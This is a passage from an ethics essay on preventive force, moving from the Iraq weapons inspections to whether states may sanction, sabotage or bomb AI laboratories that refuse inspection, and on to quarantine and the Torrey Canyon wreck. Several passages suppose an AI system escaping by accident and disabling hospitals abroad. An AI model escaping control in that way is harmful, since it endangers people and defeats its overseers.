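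Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any ballistic missile with a range of more than 150 kilometers, and to agree never to acquire nuclear weapons. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held and where, and it had to accept "urgent, on-site inspection". The formal ceasefire took effect only when Iraq accepted these terms, which it did within days.

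The inspectors destroyed more of Iraq's illegal weapons than the war had, but they often had to search for things that Iraq should have declared. In 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating altogether. The UN withdrew the inspectors that December, just before American and British planes bombed Iraq for four days, and Iraq didn't let inspectors back until November 2002.

That month the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) gives in full. The Council found that Iraq had broken its obligations and offered it "a final opportunity to comply". Inspectors could now go anywhere without notice, including Saddam Hussein's palaces, and destroy whatever illegal weapons they found. The Council also recalled its warnings of "serious consequences". The American Society of International Law's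 *Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply* reports that people widely took this phrase to include armed force. The American ambassador said the resolution contained no "hidden triggers" for war but didn't stop any country from defending itself against Iraq.

On January 27, 2003, Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led the new inspectors, presented *An Update on Inspection* (Blix, 2003) to the Council. He reported that Iraq had opened every site his teams asked to see, nearly always promptly, but that its 12,000-page declaration was mostly a reprint of old documents. About 6,500 chemical bombs were unaccounted for, and Iraq had no convincing evidence that it had destroyed its anthrax. One document was missing a table of imported material for growing bacteria, and somebody had renumbered its pages. In *Briefing on the Iraq Weapons Inspectors' 60-Day Report* the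 same day, US Secretary of State Colin Powell (2003) stressed Blix's remark that Iraq seemed not to have genuinely accepted disarmament.

Iraq was cooperating more by March 7, according to the United Nations (2003). It had destroyed 34 missiles of a type that exceeded the range limit, and some of its scientists had begun to accept private interviews. The International Atomic Energy Agency had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons program. Blix said he needed months to verify Iraq's disarmament. France, Russia and China wanted to let the inspectors continue, while the United States and Britain argued that Iraq was cooperating only because an army was ready to invade. On March 20 the United States and Britain attacked without a further resolution.

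### Why Iraq left its weapons in doubt

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group looked for the weapons. Its 2004 report, known as the Duelfer report after the group's leader, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. The group found only some old munitions from before then. Saddam had wanted the UN to believe he had disarmed so that it would lift its sanctions, but he had also wanted Iran, which he had fought for eight years, to suspect he hadn't. After his capture, he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. Some of his generals learned only in the last months before the war that Iraq had no chemical weapons.

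Fear of Iran was probably only one reason. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) that Iraqi leaders couldn't decide how much of their earlier cheating to admit. A full confession might have brought more punishment, but each partial one made people wonder what else Iraq was hiding. Iraq had also secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991, which made it very hard to prove later that they were gone.

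### Refusal as evidence of danger

Refusing inspection is weaker evidence of danger when harmless states often refuse too. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a foreign state is hiding something dangerous, and that a dangerous state would refuse inspection 90 percent of the time. If only 10 percent of harmless states would refuse, a refusal raises the chance of danger to 90 percent. If 60 percent of harmless states would refuse, it raises the chance only to 60 percent.

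Saddam's fear of Iran was the kind of reason that leads harmless states to refuse inspection, and outsiders underestimated it. McMahan goes further and says there was no good reason to suppose the weapons existed. This seems too strong, since Iraq had hidden such weapons before and couldn't account for thousands of bombs. Blix was more careful, telling the Council that the open questions neither showed nor ruled out that Iraq still had weapons. By March the evidence was improving every week, and the invaders gave up inspections, their best means of getting more.

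Even strong evidence that a state's leaders are dangerous can't make them liable if they aren't. The case of the boy with the gene for murder showed that even a reliable prediction doesn't take away a person's rights, so a misleading suspicion doesn't either. Evidence of danger can excuse an attacker, or justify the attack in the evidence-relative sense.

Refusing inspection is weaker evidence about AI accidents than about hidden weapons. Saddam knew roughly what he had, whereas the head of an AI laboratory may sincerely believe that her system is safe and be wrong. She would then turn inspectors away for the same reasons as someone whose system was safe, so a foreign government can learn little from her refusal about whether the system will escape. The refusal might show that she is overconfident, but a government would learn more about that from how she treats critics at home.

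### Refusal as a wrong

Iraq had a duty to admit the inspectors because it had accepted inspection as a condition of the ceasefire after a war it had started. McMahan asks what would have followed if Iraq had also possessed the forbidden weapons. He doubts that war would have been a necessary or proportionate response to the ceasefire violation alone. But the weapons would also have made a future Iraqi attack possible, and he thinks the violation and the danger together could have made Iraq liable to preventive force. This fits the first of his three grounds for such force, a present offense that raises the risk of a later attack.

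In fact, Iraq had broken its agreement but did not have the stockpiles. Turning inspectors away from an empty warehouse doesn't help anyone attack a neighbor. So on McMahan's account, the obstruction was a wrong that could perhaps justify milder measures, but not an invasion. Yet the milder measures also harmed ordinary Iraqis, who had no say in whether their government admitted inspectors. Blix said the sanctions took "a severe toll" until Iraq accepted a UN program that let it sell oil to buy food.

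McMahan holds that you may use force against a group for some purpose only if the group is responsible for a wrong connected with that purpose. The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks this connection is too strict. His *Liability and Just Cause* (2007) argues that once a state has given others a just cause for war, for example by invading another state, they may also pursue certain further aims, such as disarming the aggressor and deterring future aggression, even if the aggressor has done nothing that makes it liable to force for those aims. Hurka calls these aims *conditional* just causes, because they can't justify starting a war on their own. He compares the aggressor to a criminal, whom we may imprison but may not torture or use in medical experiments without his consent. Similarly, a war against an aggressor may aim at deterrence but not at increasing GDP.

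The two philosophers could easily agree that the coalition was entitled to disarm Iraq in 1991. Hurka could point to the invasion of Kuwait. McMahan could add that Iraq was responsible for the danger from its weapons, since it had used chemical weapons and had fired missiles in unprovoked attacks. Their disagreement matters more in 2003. A supporter of the invasion might adapt Hurka's view and argue that the 1991 war had only been suspended, so Iraq's old aggression still allowed others to disarm it by force. But Kuwait had been free for twelve years. If a past invasion can justify disarmament that long afterwards, it's hard to say when the permission ends.

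Suppose an AI system in one country escapes by accident and shuts down hospitals in another. The second country's hackers break into the laboratory's machines to stop it. At the same time, they could wreck an unrelated AI program in the first country that has refused inspection. On McMahan's view, they may do so only if the people behind the unrelated program are responsible for a danger that the program itself poses. Hurka's view probably does not give the hackers more freedom, because it concerns states that have given others a just cause for war, and an accident in one laboratory is a poor reason to treat a whole country as an aggressor.

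Refusing inspection can make an AI accident more likely, which brings it closer to the kind of wrong McMahan has in mind. Saddam already knew whether he was hiding weapons, but inspectors at an AI laboratory might find a fault that the staff had missed. If the laboratory keeps them out, the fault remains. A laboratory that refuses because it would rather not know is as reckless as the company head who cancels a safety test. If it has already let independent domestic experts make the same checks, refusing foreign inspectors adds much less to the danger.

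### Refusal as a forced choice, and the case of the bluffer

A refusal can also leave other governments to choose between attacking without knowing whether there is a danger and waiting, perhaps to find out too late. In the version of the paralysis case where your enemy has done nothing but decide to kill you, McMahan says his decision forces you either to kill him now or to stay exposed to a high risk of murder. Because the enemy is responsible for forcing that choice on you, killing him can be just.

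In a note, McMahan extends this idea to people who only pretend to be dangerous. Suppose a man convincingly threatens to attack you but is bluffing. You reasonably believe him and start to defend yourself, so one of you is going to be hurt. McMahan thinks the bluffer is mainly responsible for the situation and so isn't allowed to fight back, unless perhaps you use more force than the threat seemed to call for. But McMahan doesn't claim that you are justified. You may only be excused, in which case the bluffer might be allowed to make you bear a smaller share of the harm.

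Saddam deliberately left Iran in doubt about whether he had banned weapons, and he could see that the Americans shared the doubt. This is probably the best argument that he was liable although he had no stockpiles. But he wasn't a typical bluffer, because his government repeatedly said it had no such weapons, and the doubt came from its failure to prove it. The invaders also had more time than someone facing an apparent attacker, since Blix was asking for months more to inspect and had the access he needed.

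Above all, ordinary Iraqis were more likely to die than Saddam. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. If even generals didn't know the weapons were gone, conscripts and shopkeepers can't have been responsible for the bluff. McMahan's note might explain why Saddam had no right to fight back, but it doesn't make their deaths any easier to justify.

A government could bluff more openly about AI. Suppose that, to frighten its rivals, it hints that it has a superintelligent system and then refuses inspection. If a rival sabotages the program because it reasonably believes the system exists, the officials behind the bluff have a weak complaint, but engineers who never encouraged the story have a much stronger one.

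A government that only refuses inspection has threatened nobody. Everyone who keeps a secret leaves other people uncertain, and a man who won't let his neighbors search his apartment doesn't become liable to defensive harm just because they are nervous. But if they smell gas on the stairs, they may break down his door to find out whether there is a leak, though they may not destroy the apartment. The smell gives them a reason to worry that doesn't depend on his refusal.

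A foreign government in the neighbors' position should likewise start with the least harmful way to settle the question. If a laboratory's systems have already interfered with machines abroad and the laboratory refuses to explain how, breaking into its network to read the test results may be justified even if wrecking its servers would not be. But the laboratory might mistake the spying for the start of an attack.

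### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

Some researchers have tried to write rules for inspecting AI programs before a crisis. Scher and colleagues drafted an international agreement in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely. It would prohibit training any AI with more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Anyone with a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

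Article X provides for *challenge inspections* of suspected sites, modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host country must grant access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Both the host and the country that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors, who may share only information relevant to the agreement. No country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year. Each inspection needs consensus from an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself.

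Article XII allows "Protective Actions" against a state that credible evidence shows to be building superintelligence or about to start. These range from cyber sabotage and seizing chips to military attacks on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, and outside emergencies they should come only after measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publicly state what would make it stop, and may not take territory or try to change the regime. The council reviews each action afterwards, and the other members promise not to retaliate against an action that follows the rules. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in December 1998 as one of the precedents.

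Refusing an inspection isn't on the list of violations that can trigger Article XII, though the council may recommend force after any violation. The draft therefore seems to treat refusal mainly as evidence. Under the draft, anyone who trains an AI beyond the limits without permission is also presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. That would make enforcement easier, but it wouldn't change what a developer is actually trying to do. If she honestly thinks her large model is harmless, her liability has to be based on the risk she is taking. In a country that has signed, she would at least have the clear warning that Burri thinks a fair gamble requires.

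No treaty of this kind is in force, and Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the will to adopt one. Article XII would also permit force against countries that never joined.

### A state that never agreed

A treaty ordinarily binds only the states that accept it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they don't break it by keeping inspectors away from their bombs. The Security Council can impose duties on states that haven't agreed to them, as it did on Iraq. But the United States and China can both veto its resolutions, so it can't force inspections on the countries whose AI programs matter most.

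A state might still have a moral duty that doesn't depend on any promise. If you build a chemical plant beside a border, the people on the other side can reasonably ask how you know it won't explode. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill, the International Court of Justice held that a state must assess the environmental effects of a project that may do significant harm across a border. The court didn't hold that the neighbors may send in their own inspectors.

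A government that allows a dangerous AI program seems to owe other countries real assurance that the program is safe, but it has a good deal of freedom in how to provide that assurance. It could publish test results or invite experts from a neutral country. If it turns down a rival's inspectors but offers a check that is nearly as good, it does no wrong. It probably does wrong if it rejects every reasonable way of checking a program that endangers people abroad. Even then, another government that won't open its own laboratories is in a poor position to enforce the duty.

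### Innocent reasons to refuse

An inspector who can examine a frontier model closely enough to judge its safety may also learn how the company made it. An inspector who copied the model could give a rival what the company spent billions of dollars to build. A map of a country's data centers would also help anyone planning to bomb them, and the doctrine of mutual assured AI malfunction gives every government a reason to expect such plans.

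Daley (2026) describes in *Proving the Negative* how the same problem defeated an attempt to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so someone had to inspect the site. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each inspection would have reassured one side while giving it a chance to spy on the other. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Daley thinks AI will make this harder, because as analytical tools get better at catching cheats, they also get better at extracting secrets from the same data. He also describes a possible remedy, computer hardware that could use cryptography to prove how people had used it without revealing the training process.

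A state could refuse inspectors in good faith if it believed that earlier inspections had been used to spy on it. Blix complained in 2003 that Iraqi officials were making far-fetched claims that his inspectors' questions served intelligence agencies. But American newspapers had reported in 1999 that the United States used the earlier inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's military.

An honest state may also be unable to prove that it has nothing to hide. Iraqi officials asked Blix to presume them innocent unless he found something. He replied that his team presumed neither guilt nor innocence, and that only evidence would help. This was reasonable because the government had lied before, but it meant Iraq had to prove that it had destroyed items even when, it said, no documents remained. AI developers would face a harder version of this problem. A laboratory can show inspectors that one building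 has no internet connection, but not that it has no other buildings, and no set of tests can prove that a model will never misbehave.

### What an impartial inspectorate would change

*Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2004), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, proposed a way to hold governments accountable for preventive attacks. A state that wanted to attack would first have to present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to an impartial investigation afterwards. It would face a penalty if its claims proved false, but if they proved true, the countries that had opposed the attack might have to share the costs. A state that couldn't get the Council's approval could take its case to a coalition of democracies, under similar rules. Under such a system, the United States would have been penalized for being wrong about Iraq in 2003, and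 might have given Blix the extra months for inspections.

China wouldn't see the coalition of democracies as impartial, so that part of the proposal wouldn't help in a dispute over Chinese AI. The rest could be combined with an inspectorate whose staff both sides approve and whose members face prosecution if they leak secrets. Refusing such inspectors would be more suspicious than refusing a rival's spies. In the earlier example, if the better terms cut the share of harmless states that refuse from 60 percent to 10 percent, the chance that a refusing state is dangerous would rise from 60 percent to 90 percent. The state would also find it harder to claim a right to refuse, because the check would do it little harm. If other governments then had to act without knowing the truth, the state would bear more of the blame for that.

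This would strengthen the case for measures such as sanctions on the government or a block on its chip imports, but it would not make a safe program dangerous or make its engineers liable to be killed because their government refused inspection.

Inspectors can be impartial and still not protect the state that admits them. Blix's commission answered to the Security Council and had staff from 60 countries, and the United States invaded while the commission was reporting progress. Saddam had some reason to expect this, because supporting his removal had been official American policy since October 1998. A government that wants to inspect a rival's AI program should therefore promise to leave the program alone as long as the inspectors are satisfied with it. Otherwise the rival would reveal where its data centers are and get nothing in return.

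## A program of many contributors: how much harm, and to whom

A government that decides to use force against an AI program will be dealing with hundreds or thousands of people, who differ in what they know and what they could stop. The chief executive may have read every warning, while the technician who looks after the cooling system may have read none. Suppliers, investors and the host government differ in the same ways.

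McMahan faces the same difficulty when he discusses preventive war. While a government is still planning an unjust attack, the soldiers who would carry it out may know nothing about it. Yet a preventive war would kill those soldiers, because the state waging it can seldom reach the planners. Killing a country's leaders may also backfire, and it weakens a useful convention against assassination.

McMahan finds it more plausible to base these soldiers' liability on their enlistment than on their disposition to obey an order to attack. He thinks the disposition would make far too many people liable, since nearly all soldiers have it, and Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s suggested that most other people will also inflict unjust harm if someone in authority tells them to. A volunteer, by enlisting, has committed herself to following later orders. Once her government begins to plan an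 unjust war, her commitment helps to make that war possible, whether or not she knows of the plan. A conscript who has no idea what is coming bears very little responsibility, and someone who will have left the army before the attack seems to bear none.

An engineer who joins an AI company is a little like the volunteer, except that she can usually resign, so signing a contract doesn't commit her to whatever the board decides next year. But she may already be building the dangerous system, whereas the soldier is only drilling. Some of her colleagues, such as the person who designs the shutdown switch, make the program safer, and a bomb would kill them along with everyone else.

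### Lazar's dilemma

Lazar (2010), in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, argued that McMahan has no good answer to the question of how responsible people must be before an attacker may kill them. If a slight degree of responsibility is enough, soldiers in a just war may kill nearly all enemy soldiers, but they may also kill a great many civilians, who pay taxes, vote for the government and bring up the soldiers. If a high degree is required, they may not kill those civilians, but they also may not kill the many enemy soldiers who honestly think their cause is just or who contribute almost nothing. Since nobody can pick these soldiers out in a battle, McMahan would then have to be a pacifist in practice.

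Lazar points out that a Nimitz-class aircraft carrier has a crew of more than 5,500 but holds only 60 to 80 aircraft, so very few of the crew attack anyone directly. A cook on the ship makes a small contribution that the navy could do without, and so does the math teacher who once taught a future gunner. McMahan replies that civilians usually bear so little responsibility that killing them would be disproportionate, and that killing them rarely helps to win a war. Lazar thinks this is a double standard, because McMahan is stricter about soldiers' excuses than about everyone else's.

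Many people make small contributions to AI programs. Some label data or recruit staff, and others make the chips, supply the electricity or pay for the subscriptions that fund the next system. Most of them have heard that AI might be dangerous. If a small contribution to a foreseeable danger is enough to make a careful engineer liable to be killed, it seems to be enough to make these people liable too.

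Suppliers may have some protection from defensive harm because they are further from the threat. Lazar imagines a gunsmith who legally sells a gun to a man who then attacks his former boss with it. On McMahan's account the gunsmith is slightly responsible, since selling guns is risky, so the boss might be allowed to use her as a human shield. Lazar finds this counterintuitive. In *Justifying Harm*, Rodin (2011) reports a similar intuition about a man who makes a knife that someone else uses in an attack, though he admits that it is hard to explain why distance should matter. He considers the explanation that harming people far from a threat usually means using them. A government that killed the head of a chip company to frighten other suppliers would be using her death as a tool, whereas blocking a shipment of chips would only take away what the company was contributing.

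Lazar's dilemma is about killing, and death can't be divided among people according to their responsibility, as financial losses and inconvenience can. A government could let customers lose a service and shareholders lose part of their investment, and arrest only directors who ignored clear warnings. It would still misjudge some people's responsibility, but it could reverse mistakes such as wrongly freezing a bank account. The dilemma is therefore much less troubling for sanctions than for a missile strike, which hits everyone in the building regardless of their responsibility.

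### Whether a company or a state can be liable as a body

Suppose a company's rules allow it to launch a system only if the test environment is sealed and the shutdown switch works. Its three directors vote on each condition separately. Ann thinks both conditions are met. Ben thinks the environment is sealed but the switch is faulty. Carla thinks the switch works but the environment is not sealed. Each condition passes two to one, so the company launches the system, although Ben and Carla both think the launch is unsafe.

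The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit used puzzles of this kind in *Group Agency* (2011) to argue that an organization can be an agent in its own right, with judgments that don't simply reflect those of its members. If they are correct, a company may be more responsible for a danger than any of its staff. This could easily happen in a large laboratory where one team sees a warning sign and another team, unaware of it, decides to carry on.

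A company that is liable as a body could lose what it holds as a body, such as its servers, license or money. But its liability doesn't give anyone a reason to hurt Ben, who told his colleagues that the switch was faulty. An attacker would have to show what Ben himself had done to lose his protection. Philosophers who think that only individuals can be liable would reach much the same conclusion, because they would ask from the start whether Ben is liable.

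When a company loses money, its staff may lose their jobs and its investors their savings, though people who joined a risky business to make money have only a weak complaint if they make less. Citizens have a stronger complaint when another country punishes their state, because most of them never chose to join it. A state may therefore be liable to lose a data center it owns even though its citizens are not liable to go hungry under sanctions.

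Rodin thinks some institutions do connect their members more closely. In war, he says, defenders may attack anyone in the enemy's chain of command, including people who never fire a gun, and any member of a criminal conspiracy may be liable to defensive force. He suggests this is because these people share an intention to bring about harm. Voting is a weaker connection, and Rodin doubts that a citizen would be liable to be killed for voting for a sheriff who campaigned on a promise to kill the mayor, even if the citizen hoped he would do it. The staff of an AI company share an intention to build something, but none of them intends the accident, so working for a reckless boss implicates them much less than working for one who is waging a war of conquest would.

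### Bazargan's account of partial liability

If liability comes in degrees, we don't need a single line between people who may be harmed and people who may not. Lazar recounts an example of McMahan's in which a man is about to steal your vase. If he is fully to blame, you may break a bottle over his head, which is sure to work. If he is only slightly responsible, you should kick his shins instead, although the kick may fail. A defender may have to use a less reliable method to spare someone who is barely responsible. A government might have to try a cyberattack that could fail before it considered a bomb that was certain to work.

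Bazargan (2014), in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, proposes a rough formula. It multiplies the harm a person threatens by her percentage of responsibility for it. She is liable to whatever she would be liable to if she were fully to blame for threatening a harm of that smaller size. Suppose the careful driver is 5 percent responsible for threatening to kill a pedestrian, and that a broken wrist is about 5 percent as bad as death. The driver is liable to whatever the pedestrian could do to a villain trying to break her wrist, which presumably doesn't include killing him. Bazargan offers the percentages only as an illustration.

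Bazargan nevertheless thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver if nothing else will save her. The harm that goes beyond the driver's liability needs a lesser-evil justification. Such a justification normally requires a defender to prevent far more harm than she causes, but here one person dies either way. He therefore gives less weight to the extra harm when it falls on the driver. Neither woman is liable to be killed, so either death would be unfair. But the pedestrian's death would also be unfair because she would suffer while someone more responsible for the danger escaped harm.

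Murray (2014), in *Beyond Moral Responsibility and Lesser-Evils*, doubts that this is enough to justify the killing. He thinks we may sometimes also have to consider what the two people deserve for their earlier actions. His worry is fair, because Bazargan calls the driver's responsibility minimal yet relies on it twice, first to make her liable to some harm and then to discount the rest.

How we justify killing the driver matters even if we may kill her either way. If she is killed as a lesser evil, her family is owed compensation, and Bazargan thinks she may fight back. On his view, careful engineers could permissibly resist even a lethal attack on their laboratory that was justified as a lesser evil.

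The justification also affects how many people a defender may kill. McMahan (2011), in *Duty, Obedience, Desert, and Proportionality in War*, imagines that 1,000 villains are each about to kill you, and that you can save yourself only by killing them all. Many people think you may. He then replaces the villains with people who are responsible for the threats they pose but not to blame for them, and it seems that you may not kill so many. His tentative explanation is that each of these people would suffer more than a fair share of the harm, and that these small injustices eventually add up to more than the injustice of your death. Bazargan objects that McMahan can't say this if he also holds that each of them is fully liable to be killed. On Bazargan's own view, killing each of them infringes a right, which explains why it matters how many are killed.

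Under Bazargan's formula, people who threaten a catastrophe have much less protection against defensive harm. In his example, a woman takes every reasonable precaution while driving volatile materials along a freeway, but her cargo is about to explode and kill 20 people. If she is 5 percent responsible, she is as liable as someone fully to blame for one death, so she is liable to be killed. An AI accident could kill many more than 20 people.

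### A thousand staff and a million deaths

All the numbers in this example are invented. An AI program has 1,000 staff, and its next system has a 1 percent chance of killing a million people. The expected number of deaths is 10,000, or ten per staff member. That average does not by itself show that a government may kill any of them on the grounds that ten lives outweigh one.

Suppose an engineer writes code that makes training slightly faster. Her work adds one in a million to the chance of catastrophe, and she is 5 percent responsible for whatever harm we attribute to her. If we attribute to her only the risk her own work adds, the harm is one expected death, and on Bazargan's formula she is liable to no more than the careful driver is. If we attribute to her everything the program might do, the harm is 10,000 deaths, and 5 percent of that is 500, which would make her liable to be killed.

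Bazargan holds that people who plot a murder together are each responsible for all of it. If people act separately, and the harm would happen without any one of them, he is inclined to hold each responsible only for her own part. AI staff don't quite fit either description, because they work together closely but aren't plotting to hurt anyone. The formula is also meant for harm that will happen unless somebody prevents it, so applying it to a 1 percent risk already goes beyond its intended use. If the system was never going to escape, McMahan would say that the engineer was no more liable than Oppenheimer was for the feared ignition of the atmosphere.

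A low probability of harm may matter less when lives are at stake. Rodin thinks you may use lethal force against a man who is about to play Russian roulette with you, even if only one of the gun's ten chambers is loaded. But killing him removes the whole danger, whereas killing the engineer removes almost none of the danger from the AI program, and only until the company replaces her.

McMahan once used a similar point to explain why it seems wrong to kill 500 slightly responsible guards to free ten prisoners. He suggested that each guard's death would do so little for the prisoners that no guard was liable to be killed. Lazar objected that any gang could then remove its members' liability by recruiting enough of them. Rodin thinks that all 500 guards are liable, but that killing so many people would be a greater evil than leaving ten in prison. Rodin's explanation seems better, if only because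 it doesn't imply that an AI company could remove its staff's liability by hiring more people.

The government should ask how much each measure would reduce the danger and whom it would hurt. Here are some more invented numbers:

| Measure | Chance of catastrophe afterwards | Expected deaths prevented | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on the company | 0.8% | 2,000 | Staff and investors lose income |
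| Destroying the servers while the building is empty | 0.5% | 5,000 | The company loses its equipment, and customers lose services |
| Bombing the building during working hours | 0.4% | 6,000 | The same losses, and all 1,000 staff die |

Bombing the occupied building prevents the most expected deaths, 6,000, and kills 1,000 people. But the government could prevent 5,000 of those deaths without killing anyone. Bombing during working hours therefore kills 1,000 people for certain to prevent only 1,000 more expected deaths. That would be very hard to defend unless nearly everyone in the building was seriously to blame.

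Destroying the empty building's servers does much more good than sanctions, so the milder option doesn't make it unnecessary. But sabotage has risks that the table leaves out. Hospitals may depend on the same servers, and the host country may retaliate. If the attack had a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a war that killed ten million people, that would add 10,000 expected deaths, twice as many as the attack prevented, and most of the victims wouldn't be liable to any harm.

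### Why liability is not permission

Harming a liable person can be wrong because of what would happen to others, as in Steinhoff's case of the dictator's son. Rodin's example is a murderer who is also a surgeon whose five patients will die without him.

Bazargan makes necessity part of liability itself. If a painful pinch would stop the careful driver, she is liable to nothing worse. Likewise, a company that would obey a court order isn't liable to have its servers wrecked.

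Force must also have some prospect of working. In 2026 a researcher modeled what would happen if the United States or China attacked the other's computing hardware and the victim kept racing. Destroying as much as 90 percent of the existing hardware made little lasting difference by itself, because each year's new chips would add more computing power than the previous year's. Attacks on chip factories caused longer delays if they came early, when there would be the least evidence that an attack was necessary. None of the simulated attacks in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years, even when the attacker kept destroying new data centers. The victim's government could also cancel much of the delay by giving its surviving chips to its leading laboratory. These results depend on assumptions about how fast AI would improve, and nobody has tested them in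 practice.

A delay of a few years could still be valuable. Rodin suggests that putting off a harm can count as defense, because sometimes that is all anyone can do. During that time, researchers might learn how to control the system, and governments might negotiate. But the attack could also push the program into fortified sites under military command, where the staff would worry more about the next attack than about safety. If the program resumed with the same 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the attack would have postponed the 10,000 expected deaths without preventing any.

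Whether defensive force is permissible also depends on who uses it. Rodin describes someone who deliberately provokes a man with diminished responsibility into attacking him, so that he can kill the man and plead self-defense. The provoker is not permitted to kill the man, though he would have been if someone else had provoked the attack. A government whose own laboratories started a race is in a similar position if it attacks a rival for joining. It may have no right to sabotage the rival's program until it has restrained its own.

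Just war theorists have traditionally held that only a legitimate authority may start a war, partly because war commits a whole population to its consequences. A strike on a foreign data center could do the same. Even if every director of the laboratory is liable, an official who orders a strike out of personal conviction, without the approval the law requires, makes a decision that belongs to other people.

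### Private violence

In 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to the criminal complaint, the suspect had written that if he was going to urge others to kill, he must lead by example.

Even if Altman were liable to defensive harm, the attack on him would have been unjustified. OpenAI could have replaced him and carried on. People who wanted to stop the company could still go to court, lobby legislators or protest, and nobody had authorized the attacker to act for them. An attack meant to set an example also uses the victim to send a message, which is very different from stopping him in the middle of a crime.

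AI safety advocates condemned the attack, some simply because trying to murder people is evil. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also argued that private violence could not prevent extinction. He reasoned that if someone destroyed one company, its researchers would go to others, so only an international agreement could stop them all. He added that nonviolent movements tend to achieve more of their aims than violent ones.

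Yudkowsky does think that states should enforce such an agreement, by attacking data centers if necessary. He distinguishes this from vigilantism because lawful force is predictable. A state announces a rule and the consequences of breaking it, so people can stay safe by following the rule. People can't protect themselves from vigilantes this way, because each vigilante decides what counts as an offense.

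Some of his readers replied that states can be lawless too. One cited the English Civil War, in which Parliament fought a king who was violating the country's norms. This example does little to justify vigilantes, since Parliament was an established institution that could raise an army and make laws. Another reader asked what people should do if governments refuse to act against AI. But a government's failure to act doesn't make a firebomb more likely to stop AI development.

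The objection does show that being a state isn't enough. If a government secretly sabotages a foreign laboratory without any published rule allowing it, the attack might still be justified in an emergency, but it lacks the predictability that Yudkowsky thinks makes state force better than a vigilante's.

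## A danger for which no one is liable: quarantine and the Torrey Canyon

Published rules about when a government may use force would also have to cover developers who aren't liable to it. Public health officers already work under rules like these, because they sometimes have to confine people who have done nothing wrong.

Mary Mallon, a cook in New York, carried typhoid without feeling ill. In 1907 health officers traced several outbreaks to her kitchens and isolated her on an island in the East River. She wasn't to blame for the outbreaks, because hardly anyone then knew that a healthy person could spread the disease. The officers released her in 1910, when she promised to stop cooking. She later went back to cooking under a false name, and in 1915 she infected 25 people at a maternity hospital. Two of them died. This time the city confined her until her death in 1938.

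By 1915 Mallon had heard that her cooking could infect people, so she was probably liable to some force. In 1907 she wasn't, but most people would still have wanted the officers to stop her. Stopping her placed a burden on her for everyone else's safety, so everyone else had a duty to share it by making her comfortable and replacing her wages. New York did this badly. The laundry work it found for her in 1910 paid less than cooking, and a better income might have kept her from going back to cooking. The officers also had to use the mildest measure that would work, and few people would think they would have been justified in killing her to prevent a handful of deaths.

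A government could treat a careful AI company in much the same way. It could make the company disconnect a suspect system while experts examined it, and compensate it for the lost business. Other companies would then have less reason to hide their own problems. But New York had no authority to confine a cook in Ireland, and a government ordinarily has none over foreign laboratories. In 1967 Britain had to decide what to do about a danger outside its territory.

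### The wreck on the Seven Stones

At about nine in the morning on March 18, 1967, the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* hit the Seven Stones reef at 17 knots. *A Brief Chronology of 'Torrey Canyon' Events* places the reef 15 miles west of Land's End, the southwestern tip of England. The ship was carrying about 117,000 tons of crude oil from the Persian Gulf to Wales. The reef was outside British territorial waters, and the ship wasn't British. Rares explains in *Ships that changed the law* that the owner was a company registered in Bermuda, the flag was Liberian, and the captain and crew were Italian.

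The British government considered pumping the oil into other ships, refloating the tanker, and burning the oil. Prime Minister Harold Wilson told Parliament that pumping was impossible because the ship's own pumps had failed, no tanker large enough could safely come near, and a single spark might have blown up the wreck (Hansard, 1967). The crew had already left in rough seas, the captain last, according to Professional Mariner's *Torrey Canyon alerted the world to the dangers that lay ahead*. A Dutch salvage company tried to refloat the ship on the high spring tides, and an explosion killed the head of its team.

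Bombing the ship to burn its oil was risky, because the bombs might spill the oil without igniting it. Another tanker had burned in the Persian Gulf for more than two months, and much of its oil had never caught fire. But on March 26 gales broke the *Torrey Canyon* in two, and the next day it broke again. The owners gave their insurers notice of abandonment at 9:30 on the morning of March 28, according to a written answer in Hansard by the Home Secretary, Roy Jenkins. Navy aircraft began bombing at four that afternoon and continued for two more days.

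About 80,000 tons of oil had escaped by then. Jenkins believed that the bombing destroyed nearly all of the remaining 40,000 tons, but the Plymouth scientists reported that the fires soon died and some oil kept leaking. *TORREY CANYON, United Kingdom, 1967*, by ITOPF, the shipping industry's advisers on oil spills, describes the operation as only partially successful.

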